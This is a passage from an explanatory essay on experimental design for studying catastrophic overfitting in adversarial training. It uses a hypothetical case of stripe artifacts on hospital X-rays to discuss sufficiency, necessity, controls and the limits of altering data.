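**Is the cause sufficient?** The engineers could add the stripes to another hospital's X-rays, on which training had been stable. If training then collapses, the stripes are enough to cause the failure under those conditions. They might have no effect with a smaller attack budget or with PGD instead of FGSM. The feature-strength sweep and the superposition experiments are tests of this kind.

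To test whether the stripes are necessary for the collapse, the engineers could remove them from their own images. If training still collapses, something else can cause the failure. If training becomes stable, the stripes were probably needed at this hospital, but another hospital's training could still collapse for a different reason. Nakkiran's black and white images show that non-robust features are not necessary for adversarial vulnerability in general. The closest test for catastrophic overfitting was filtering fine detail out of CIFAR-10, which prevented the collapse at 8/255 but not at 16/255.

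Varying the strength of the stripes can help decide between two explanations for why they harm robustness. If stripes are harmful only because they are easy to learn, stronger stripes should be at least as harmful. If they are harmful because an attacker can erase them, very strong stripes should not reduce robustness on striped images. Harm that rises and then falls as the stripes get stronger, as it does for inserted patterns, therefore supports the second explanation better than a single collapse in robustness would.

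A good control changes only the suspected cause. Adding stripes also changes the images' brightness and texture, so the engineers could put the same stripes on randomly chosen X-rays, regardless of diagnosis. If training still collapses, the link between stripes and diagnosis is not the reason. Ilyas and colleagues' control isolated the cause well because they kept the rebuilding procedure and changed only the network that guided it. The projection control for catastrophic overfitting did so less well because it removed part of the photographs along with the overlap.

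An inserted feature may predict the label more reliably than natural ones do. In a simple experiment, the engineers would put stripes on every pneumonia image and on no healthy one. A network could then bring its training loss to zero by using the stripes alone. In the hospital's real data, perhaps 70% of pneumonia images and 10% of healthy ones have stripes. If the two groups are equally large, stripes alone can lower the loss only from 0.69, the value for guessing, to about 0.49, and the network can still lower it much further by using the lungs.

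A model is unusually likely to learn a shortcut from a pattern that appears on every image and perfectly predicts the label. The pattern's constant strength is also unusual. If the strength of natural stripes varied evenly from 0 to 20 brightness levels and only strengths between 6 and 10 caused trouble, a fifth of the striped images would be in the harmful range. An inserted pattern can put all of them in that range.

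Real photographs may contain many weak features that together predict the label well. Researchers could test how much the artificial design matters by lowering the share of images with the correct pattern from 100% to, say, 90% and then 70%, varying the pattern's strength between images, and checking whether training still collapses.

### The case for altering data, and its limit

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defend controlled changes to the data as a standard and informative research tool, since nobody can switch the non-robust features of a real photograph on and off. The method has worked before. Shah and colleagues, for example, used digits to show that networks can ignore an entire photograph, which was not apparent from the networks' high test accuracy.

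The main objection is that even if all of this is true, adversarial training may fail on unaltered images for a different reason. High curvature and a sudden loss of robustness appear with both altered and unaltered images, but that is weak evidence of a shared cause. Similarly, injecting someone with a bacterium may give them a fever, and the dose may determine how high it goes, but this doesn't show that the bacterium causes most fevers, since many infections produce the same symptom.

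The dispute over adversarial examples suggests a more specific symptom to look for. A new network can learn to recognise a class from perturbations that use real features of that class, but not from perturbations that exploit bugs. Researchers could test this on ordinary CIFAR-10 by making PGD examples against a network just before and just after it collapses, giving them shifted labels, and training a new network on each set. If the network trained on the post-collapse examples classified ordinary photographs more accurately than the other, that would suggest the collapsed network had come to rely more on natural non-robust features. If it was less accurate, the collapsed network's weaknesses would look more like Nakkiran's bugs.
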